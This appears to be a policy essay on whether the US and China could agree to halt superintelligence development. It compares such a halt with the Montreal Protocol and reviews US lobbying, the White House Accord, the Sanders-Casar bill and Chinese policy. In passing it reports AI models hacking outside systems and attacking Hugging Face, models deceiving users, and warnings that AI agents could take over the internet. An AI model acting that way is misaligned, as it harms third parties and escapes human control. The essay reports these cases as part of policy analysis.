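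Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion to the fund by July 2007. In 2013 the fund agreed to give China up to $385 million to stop making HCFCs (less harmful substitutes) by 2030, according to ACHR News' *Agreement Will Eliminate China's Production of HCFCs* (2013). China's timing suggests that the money mattered, but the threat of trade restrictions applied during the same period, so their effects are hard to separate.

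Even these modest sums worried the US government. In 1990 White House chief of staff John Sununu announced support for the fund on the understanding that it would not set a precedent. He gave three conditions for such payments: adequate scientific evidence of the problem, strong evidence that the agreed measures would solve it, and reasonable and predictable costs. A fund to compensate countries for halting AI would have trouble meeting any of these conditions today.

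MIRI's draft would similarly restrict chip sales to non-members, but this is a weak threat to China, which already can't buy the best American chips. Better access to chips would be a more attractive offer, and perhaps the closest equivalent to the Multilateral Fund. But chips would give China more of the compute it would need for a breakout, whereas money for new refrigerator factories didn't help it make more CFCs.

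### The CFC-11 violation

The Protocol banned all production of CFC-11, a chemical used to make foam, by 2010. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006. But *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) found that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, since 2012, and concluded that someone was probably making the chemical again.

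*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to estimate that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by foam makers in the same area. The evidence therefore points to companies breaking the rules rather than to a secret state programme.

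China inspected factories and tightened enforcement. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) reports that global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, or 26 percent, in a single year. Emissions in 2019 were 52,000 tonnes, close to the 2008–2012 average. Eastern China accounted for around 60 percent of the fall from the 2014–2017 level, although the uncertainty is large. The illegal production left between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in foam and equipment, which will leak out over many years.

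This is a fairly good result for the Montreal Protocol. Foreign scientists detected a violation without entering China, and Beijing responded within about a year of the first report. But the inspectors found only small amounts of production, far less than the air measurements implied, and by 2021 nobody had identified where the rest of the global increase in emissions came from.

A halt treaty could not rely on such slow detection. About five years passed between the rise in emissions and its discovery, far longer than the 12 months a cheat would need to catch up in Gan's main example. CFC-11 is also easier to detect because it escapes into air that anyone can sample, whereas small AI clusters and research leave no comparable trace.

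### How far the comparison applies to AI

| | CFCs in the late 1980s | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Expensive, but potentially profitable for producers | Existing and specialised AI can meet some of the demand |
| Size of the industry | About $1 billion a year in sales | About $670 billion in spending on computing clusters by the largest US technology companies in 2026 |
| Agreement on the harm | Incomplete in 1987, much stronger by 1988 | Experts remain divided |
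| Military value | Some military uses, but no decisive advantage | Possibly decisive |
| Detection from outside | Air samples can reveal large violations | Satellites can find large data centres, but not small clusters or research |

The row on harm is the most encouraging for advocates of a halt. Governments agreed to halve CFC production before scientists had settled what caused the Antarctic hole, so they don't always wait for proof. But they had measurements showing a 40 percent loss of ozone and a well-understood link between ozone loss and cancer, whereas nobody can yet measure how close AI is to causing a catastrophe.

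Military value may be the most serious difference between CFCs and superintelligence. Armed forces used CFCs and related chemicals but could replace them without losing a war. A country that expected superintelligence to disable its rival's weapons would demand far more assurance before giving it up, and money could not easily compensate it if that assurance proved false.

In earlier work that Gan cites, Barrett argues that environmental treaties succeed when they are self-enforcing, meaning that countries find it in their own interest to join and comply. In a 2008 article, Barrett writes that a treaty must attract members, get them to comply, and still require large changes in what they do. Attempts to meet one requirement often undermine another. For instance, tougher penalties may lead countries to ask for weaker limits.

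The Montreal Protocol met all three, partly because American interests and DuPont's commercial hopes had already made large cuts acceptable. Trade restrictions and payments then brought in countries that had less reason to join. With a halt treaty, the United States and China would be the reluctant countries, and there is no larger group of members to pay or pressure them.

Barrett thinks Kyoto failed partly because violators had to punish themselves. A country that exceeded its limit was supposed to make extra cuts in the next period, but it could demand a generous new limit before agreeing to take part in that period. MIRI's draft has a similar weakness, because either the United States or China could veto a finding that it had broken the agreement.

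The World Trade Organization avoids this problem by letting the injured party retaliate. In 2003 President George W. Bush lifted illegal tariffs on steel shortly before the European Union was due to impose tariffs on American goods. Under a halt, the obvious retaliation would be to resume AI development, which a government that feared a catastrophe might not dare to do.

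## Industry, Congress and the White House in the United States

American AI companies would gain little commercially from a halt, unlike DuPont, which had substitutes for CFCs to sell. In 2025 and 2026 they spent heavily to influence Congress, state governments and elections. Yet by September 2026 the heads of several leading companies were calling for slower progress, while the White House was resisting new rules.

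### What the companies would lose

Investors value AI companies largely on what future models might earn. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In its leaked prospectus for a public share sale, Anthropic laid out a path to more than $2 trillion and warned investors that the technology could pose existential risks to humanity.

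A halt would remove much of the reason for AI companies' valuations. Competition would probably push down the price of existing models once no company could offer a better one. The losses would also reach chipmakers, construction firms and people whose pensions hold technology shares. A president who agreed to a halt might have to defend a sharp fall in the stock market by pointing to a catastrophe that never happened.

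### Lobbying and election spending

Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Meta's total also covers subjects such as privacy and child safety, so the company spent less than that lobbying on AI. Election spending was larger and aimed more directly at AI rules. Much of it went through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates.

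| Group | Main backers | Money | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife | $125 million raised in 2025 | Light national rules that override state laws |
| Meta's super PACs | Meta | About $65 million planned for state elections in 2026 | State candidates friendly to the AI industry |
| Public First Action | Anthropic, among others | $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026 | Safety rules and chip export controls |

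These figures predate most of the campaigning for the November 2026 elections, so they probably understate the final spending. They also show that the industry is divided, although the two sides disagreed about safety rules, not about whether to stop development.

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, as its first target. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A halt would cost the companies far more than these requirements, so a member of Congress who backed one could expect at least as much opposition.

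### The fight over state laws

The industry's biggest legislative effort was to have federal law override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing many of these state laws. Republican governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups objected, and in July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again with the annual defence bill that autumn and failed.

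Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and states kept legislating. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois.

The Senate vote is good evidence that the industry can lose badly in Congress, even with the White House on its side. But the senators who won were protecting the states' freedom to make their own rules, a cause much easier for a conservative to support than closing down a line of research. A halt would also require sweeping federal power, which many of them distrust.

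### The argument that limits help China

Opponents of regulation often say that any limit on American companies would help China. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes Trump telling the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", by which he meant AI in general. He added that the United States was far ahead of China and would stay ahead. In his December 2025 order, he argued that American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win.

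Like the race objection in general, this argument is stronger against a limit on American companies alone than against a treaty that also binds China.

Companies also disagree about what helps China. Nvidia has argued that export controls strengthen its Chinese competitor Huawei, while Anthropic wants to keep strict controls. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China in return for the US government receiving a quarter of the revenue. Each company's view of the national interest fits its business, since Nvidia sells chips abroad and Anthropic does not.

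### The companies' calls to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic said that the ability to slow AI development worldwide would "likely be a good thing", To Vima reported. The company had published internal data on its progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* treats that publication as arguably more important than the company's disputes with the government the same month.

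Many AI workers shared the concern. The July statement by AI company employees had 1,134 signatures when the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy in *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Almost a quarter signed anonymously.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve its models more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI models that had attacked Hugging Face. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet.

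His plan has three steps.

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and with attention to the difficulty of verifying compliance.

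Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators, whatever its competitors or China did. It did not commit unilaterally to the limits on progress, which would need an industry-wide agreement and, in some forms, government support to overcome legal obstacles. Amodei also wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He thought coordination could provide more time without the United States losing its lead.

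Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that other company leaders quickly joined the call, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. By 23 September, technology executives were urging the United Nations to act, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

That month, Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", as Basu reported. But on 29 September the company unveiled products designed to make AI more capable and independent. The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Delaying a share sale may relieve some pressure to grow, but it does not require a company to train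 or release models more slowly.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators. He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and evaluators. It would also pace the most advanced development and set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic had taken some first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. Amodei also wanted Washington to seek safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

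But Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great and that developers can make it safe. Anthropic therefore supports advocates of binding regulation but opposes those who want a halt. It wants the government to license AI somewhat as it licenses aircraft. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the government should be able to block the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

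Some critics doubt the company's motives. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, describes pacing as a moat that protects the leading companies from competitors. That suspicion is reasonable for a slowdown whose rules the leaders help to write. It would be less plausible as an explanation for supporting a halt, which would destroy much of those companies' value.

Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that Amodei's plan relies too little on other countries. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a deal. If China insisted on racing, Lifland would have the United States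 resume as slowly as it could without losing.

Even Amodei's more modest aim, a slowdown, is hard for the United States to achieve alone. He wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but most estimates put the American lead over China at six to nine months. A slowdown gives up less than a full stop, and tighter export controls might lengthen the lead. Without China's participation, though, American companies would probably have to speed up again before they had gained two years.

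Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. That assumption matters because a halt is unnecessary if developers can make superintelligence safe with a year or two of extra work, but pacing is not enough if they need decades.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" as the official name for AI. The six companies agreed to four layers of checks (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

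- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also keep models from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

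The accord creates no legal duties, although it mentions that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. His vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

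Trump then put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of an AI task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its members have to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). The administration's position may therefore be less settled than the president's speeches suggest.

On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for its controls by 31 December. The companies committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*,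 gives the same January deadlines. The accord remains nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

An auditor hired under the accord will check whether a company's controls work, and a company that passes can train a model of any size. If it fails, its board is responsible for making it fix the problem. An inspector under MIRI's draft halt treaty would instead look for training runs that no company may carry out, however good its controls, and would share the findings with China.

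The accord could still help with a later treaty. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, and the accord should give more outsiders experience working inside AI companies. But auditors chosen and paid by American companies would not satisfy Beijing.

| | Binding? | What companies must stop | Does it cover China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise on evaluators | No | Nothing | No |
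| White House Accord | No | Nothing | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, if it became law | Superintelligence permanently, and other advanced development until new rules exist | No, but it would make seeking agreements US policy |
| MIRI's draft | Yes, if governments adopted it | New training runs above 10^24 FLOP | Yes |

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled the strictest proposal in Congress. Sanders is an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Their bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy such systems.

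*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, AI that people could easily modify to do so, or AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". A new department would supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence.

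The first definition is much broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence because it includes AI that only equals people. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has such traits. This is a serious drafting problem, since current models sometimes deceive users. A FLOP limit is a cruder measure of danger, but a company can tell in advance whether it would exceed it.

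The sponsors would make it American policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. The new department would work with the State Department on agreements to ban it. The domestic ban would take effect whether or not China agreed to one. The president would still control the negotiations, and one who disliked the idea could hold talks without trying to reach a deal.

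Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) supports a federal AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but opposes a permanent, unilateral ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but preferred a more measured approach. He had earlier urged Trump and Xi to reach an enforceable, verifiable deal.

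The bill also has supporters in the industry. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thinks current development will most likely result in an existential catastrophe. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, also backed the bill.

Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it has not passed when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trump's veto would remain the main obstacle after the November elections, because he is president until January 2029 and Congress would need two-thirds of the votes in both houses to override him.

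A narrower bill might have better prospects. Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, wants Congress to set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which overlaps with the ban that Sanders and Casar, two leading progressives, propose on AI that can modify its own functions. The three would probably disagree about how strict to be. Republicans might also be open to some version, since the Republican senator Josh Hawley joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in 2025 in proposing compulsory federal testing of advanced AI.

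### What the public thinks

Polls find broad support for restricting superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Sixty-four percent thought that developers should not build superhuman AI until they had proved it safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5 percent favoured fast development with little regulation. The 64 percent includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who would accept superintelligence once it was safe.

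The polling company Gallup asked 3,128 adults in April and May 2025 whether the priority should be to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or to develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. Large majorities of both Republicans and Democrats favoured rules. But about four in five respondents also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and a permanent halt would prevent the country from extending its lead.

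Both surveys came before the Hugging Face incident and the companies' warnings, so opposition to superintelligence may have grown since. But answers to surveys like these are a poor guide to how people would vote. For example, national polls regularly find that more than 80 percent of Americans support background checks on all gun purchases. When Maine voted on expanding the checks in 2016, the measure lost with about 48 percent, and a similar one in Nevada won by less than one percentage point. In 2013, a bill to expand the checks got 54 votes in the US Senate but needed 60.

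People who agree with a general idea may turn against a detailed proposal once opponents have spent money attacking it, or may care more about other issues when they choose a candidate. Support for a halt would be especially vulnerable because a halt would hurt investors, workers and customers immediately, while its main benefit would be invisible.

### The least blocked route

The United States could commit itself to a halt in several ways.

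| Route | Who must agree | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal treaty | The president and two-thirds of senators voting | A third of the Senate can block it |
| Agreement approved by Congress | The president and majorities in both houses | Opponents in the Senate can usually force a 60-vote threshold |
| Agreement on the president's own authority | The president | A successor can drop it, and it may not bind companies |
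| Domestic ban | Congress, and the president unless two-thirds override a veto | China can keep going |

A president acting alone could start quickly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, citing unspecified national security concerns. The order shows that this administration is willing to restrict AI companies when it sees a threat, even though it prefers self-regulation. The president could probably also agree to exchange information with China or to notify it before large training runs.

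Stopping American companies from training models at home would be harder to justify without Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War. A 1961 law requires a treaty or an act of Congress before the United States limits its armaments in a militarily significant way. It is unsettled whether that law covers AI, but a company facing ruin would have a strong reason to sue.

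An agreement approved by ordinary legislation is therefore the route to a lasting commitment with the fewest obstacles. Congress approved the SALT I freeze this way, and a law approving an AI agreement could also give the government the power to enforce it. The president would first have to reach a deal with China, and that would address the complaint that American companies were stopping alone. Support for such a deal already extends beyond the ban's sponsors. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, has called for an agreement with Beijing on basic inspections and safety standards.

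This route is more likely to produce a limit on recursive self-improvement, with inspections, than a complete halt. Amodei has proposed such a limit, and the Sanders and Casar bill contains a related ban. Few people in Congress and almost none of the companies' leaders support stopping altogether. The route also depends on a president who wants a deal. Trump could probably bring more Republican votes to an agreement with China than a Democrat could, much as Reagan's hostility to communism helped him win support for the INF Treaty. But in September Trump told the United Nations that he still opposed any global scheme to control AI.

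## China's political system and distrust between the two governments

An American president who wanted a lasting halt would have to win over Congress. China's leaders could commit their country more easily, but they would still need regulators, local officials and companies to obey. In one red-team study, a researcher looked for ways that ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, could fail in a one-party state.

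### How the treaty might fail in China

The study focuses on the plan's first phase, a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. It compares four of the plan's assumptions with how Chinese officials have handled technology companies, finance, pollution and energy, and adds a short fictional scenario for each. The researcher wrote it for a brief policy exercise that ControlAI helped host, and used published cases rather than interviews or new data. The study can therefore identify weak spots but can't estimate how likely they are to matter.

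| What the plan assumes | How it could fail in China | Suggested change |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators are independent of politicians | Officials and companies press them to overlook violations | Aim for competence, transparency and outside inspection |
| Local governments enforce national rules | Local officials protect a company that brings growth and prestige | Central inspections, with foreign training and equipment |
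| Companies police themselves | A company trains several models below the limit and merges them | Tamper-resistant records, and Party committees inside companies |
| The state keeps its promise | Leaders resume development once China can make its own advanced chips | Rewards for staying and sanctions for leaving, from the start |

*A Narrow Path* would let national regulators stop training runs, prosecute individuals and break up companies. The researcher replies that China doesn't even aspire to regulatory independence. In 2020 the securities regulator followed orders to block a share sale by Ant Group, a financial technology company, after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulation and alarmed the central authorities. Ant was one of the country's most powerful companies, and the sale, which was days away, would have been the largest in history. But leaders who wanted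 a halt could use the same power against an AI company.

Beijing may find local officials harder to control. Between 2013 and 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported air pollution and disabled monitors to protect their factories, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. The illegal CFC-11 emissions that scientists later detected came mainly from around the same two provinces. The researcher expects local officials to protect AI companies and data centres in the same way, and gives as examples the speech-recognition company iFlytek in Anhui and the cloud computing centres in Guizhou.

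China's ban on bitcoin mining is a closer precedent, though the study doesn't use it. Mining, like AI training, takes buildings full of specialised chips. After Beijing ordered a crackdown in 2021, researchers at Cambridge University estimated that China's share of the world's bitcoin computing fell from more than 40 percent to zero within months. By September their estimate was back above 20 percent, and some miners had probably hidden their location all along. If AI followed the same pattern, Beijing could quickly shut down large, visible data centres but would struggle to find small ones.

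The researcher also thinks Chinese AI companies would be more willing than Western ones to break the rules, because they face fierce competition and weak liability, and their internal oversight boards have little power. The main example is Pinduoduo, a shopping company whose apps exploited flaws in Android phones to collect users' data. One case can't establish a difference between countries, and American companies have also evaded rules. The researcher suggests that the Communist Party committees inside many Chinese technology companies could watch for violations. These committees would report to the Party, though, so they would help only while its leaders wanted the treaty to work.

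The study suggests China's civil nuclear industry as a model, where international inspectors work alongside two Chinese agencies that answer to the Party. This is a limited precedent, because China is one of the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises and so chooses which civilian sites to make available for inspection. China's chemical plants are a better example, since inspections there are compulsory.

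The researcher leaves open the possibility of a treaty with China. Central control might even help, since Beijing could order every leading company to follow the same safety rules. The study also suggests that the American government and companies may currently be the bigger obstacle, and that telling Chinese officials they can't comply could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

### What China already regulates

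Chinese law gives regulators considerable power over publicly available AI. Since 2023, companies have had to register many chatbots and pass a security assessment before releasing them. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should check that a model refuses at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, many of them political. But the 2023 rules exempt models that companies do not offer to the public. Beijing would need new rules to limit training, and its regulators have little experience enforcing such limits.

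Enforcement is also irregular. The red-team study cites a 2025 report on AI safety in China, which found that the two main regulators enforce the rules through periodic campaigns and apply them unevenly. Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, argued the same year that Beijing tightens its AI rules when it feels confident about its economy and technology and loosens them when it fears falling behind. If so, American pressure that leaves China further behind may make its leaders less willing to restrict AI.

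Official documents take loss of control seriously. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a government-backed standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, covers the danger that AI could escape human control. Beijing released another update in September 2026 (The News International, *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026). The same month, the minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of China's political regime (Rao, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, 2026).

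That fear could give the Party a reason to want a halt even if it doesn't accept the argument that superintelligence could cause human extinction. A superintelligence that nobody controlled would end the Party's rule too. But so far, officials have responded to the risk with monitoring, technical standards and emergency plans, not limits on how capable AI may become.

### What Beijing wants from AI

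China's leaders are counting on AI for growth. The State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025 aims to raise adoption of AI agents and smart devices above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The state news agency Xinhua, in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), valued the country's core AI industries at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025 and counted over 6,200 AI companies.

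Much of this programme could continue under a halt, because factories and hospitals can use existing models. The main losses would be better general-purpose models and faster Chinese chips.

*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (Xi, 2026), delivered at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, set out the official position. Xi wanted AI to be a trusted tool that stays "always under human control". He also called for open-source development and help for poorer countries, and urged governments to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a familiar Chinese complaint about American export controls. Both Xi and Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang have presented safety measures as making fast progress possible. Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop with both speed and stability, and Ding told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver can't accelerate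 with confidence unless the brakes work.

At the same conference, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes its purpose as promoting cooperation and making AI beneficial, safe and fair. Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil were among the founders, and the United States has not joined. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and planned to focus on practical partnerships and building capacity in developing countries, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

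China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that the business magazine Caixin saw WAICO as an attempt to shape the governance of technology outside the United Nations. But Xi says he wants the UN to have an important role, and the UN secretary-general attended the signing. Either way, WAICO would be an awkward choice to oversee a halt, because its members want more access to AI and Washington would be unlikely to accept inspectors from a body that China founded and hosts.

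China can ratify an international agreement quickly, as it did with WAICO. China's foreign minister signed the agreement on 16 July, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The committee handled a water law and a law on Antarctica in the same session. A halt would be far more contentious inside the government, but if it failed, it would probably not be at the formal vote.

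China's diplomacy elsewhere also emphasizes development. In July, China hosted an AI forum in Chengdu for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) group, which includes the United States. The forum's statement (APEC, 2026) encourages safety-first development, wider adoption, market-oriented policies and open-source models with strong safeguards, but it sets no limit on capability. The two governments can evidently agree on a text about AI safety if it doesn't require either of them to stop anything.

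### Chinese views on superintelligence

Some of China's most eminent computer scientists want to stop superintelligence. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, signed the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. So did Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu. Yao has said that AI poses a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons, according to the South China Morning Post article that urged Trump and Xi to sign a treaty. At a 2024 meeting in Beijing, both men and a group of Western scientists proposed "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, which is close to the limit on recursive self-improvement that Amodei now wants.

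Chinese companies are moving in the other direction. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented the company's roadmap to superintelligence, which he said only begins with AGI. In the final stage, AI improves itself and surpasses people, which a halt would forbid. DeepSeek's stated goal is AGI. Chen Deli, one of its senior researchers, said at a conference in November 2025 that AI might take over most human work within 10 to 20 years and that he was pessimistic about its effect on society, but he did not call for development to stop.

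Chinese officials reacted coldly when American executives proposed a slowdown in September 2026. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition served nobody. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told The News International that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, and called AI a "core sovereignty capability".

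Government advisers have been blunter. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount". Gao thought regulation should make AI systems trustworthy and not hold the technology back.

Some of the argument for a halt has nonetheless appeared in China's state press. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), published in the Global Times, argued that declaring a winner of the AI race would not remove the technology's shared risks. Advocates of a halt say the same about superintelligence. But the experts Chen cites want the major powers to coordinate the industry's development, not to end part of it.

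None of these rejections was a response to a halt treaty. Guo and Gao were responding to American companies that wanted to slow down while keeping their country's lead, and Beijing has never said publicly what it would do if Washington offered to stop too. *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026) quotes China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, as saying that the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes". Chinese officials seem willing to discuss joint restraint, but nothing they have said suggests they want development to stop.

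### How chip controls make a halt look like containment

The United States first imposed broad limits on sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules repeatedly since. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to satisfy the earlier limits, then allowed it again that summer.

The US last tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes two main changes.

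- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, which Washington considers likely routes to China. American companies that run data centres in those countries are exempt.
- Foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China must get an American licence within 90 days or risk losing future chips. Systems used by online retailers and social media companies are exempt.

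The second change closes what Washington regards as a loophole that let Chinese companies rent the best chips in Malaysia or Thailand when they could not buy them. Guo accused the United States of using national security as a pretext and promised countermeasures, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). The rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting (date from EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026), and the two leaders left the dispute unresolved. At least two of the five countries the rule singles out, Indonesia and Brazil, are founding members of WAICO.

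The shortage is affecting Chinese companies. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that in November Tencent said its next model would be late, and Alibaba expected its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028. The founder of MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, gave its new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and blamed limited computing power. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) adds that MiniMax had redesigned the model and made it 55 times as efficient as two months earlier. That figure is the company's own and covers one system, but it illustrates a problem for any treaty that relies on limiting compute. Shortages give developers a strong reason to find methods that need fewer chips, and a halt treaty would then have to lower its limits sooner.

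Beijing could see a halt as a stricter version of the export controls on chips. Those controls deny China foreign chips but leave it free to design its own. MIRI's draft would also stop Huawei from designing faster ones. American chip designers would have to stop too, but they would be ahead when they did.

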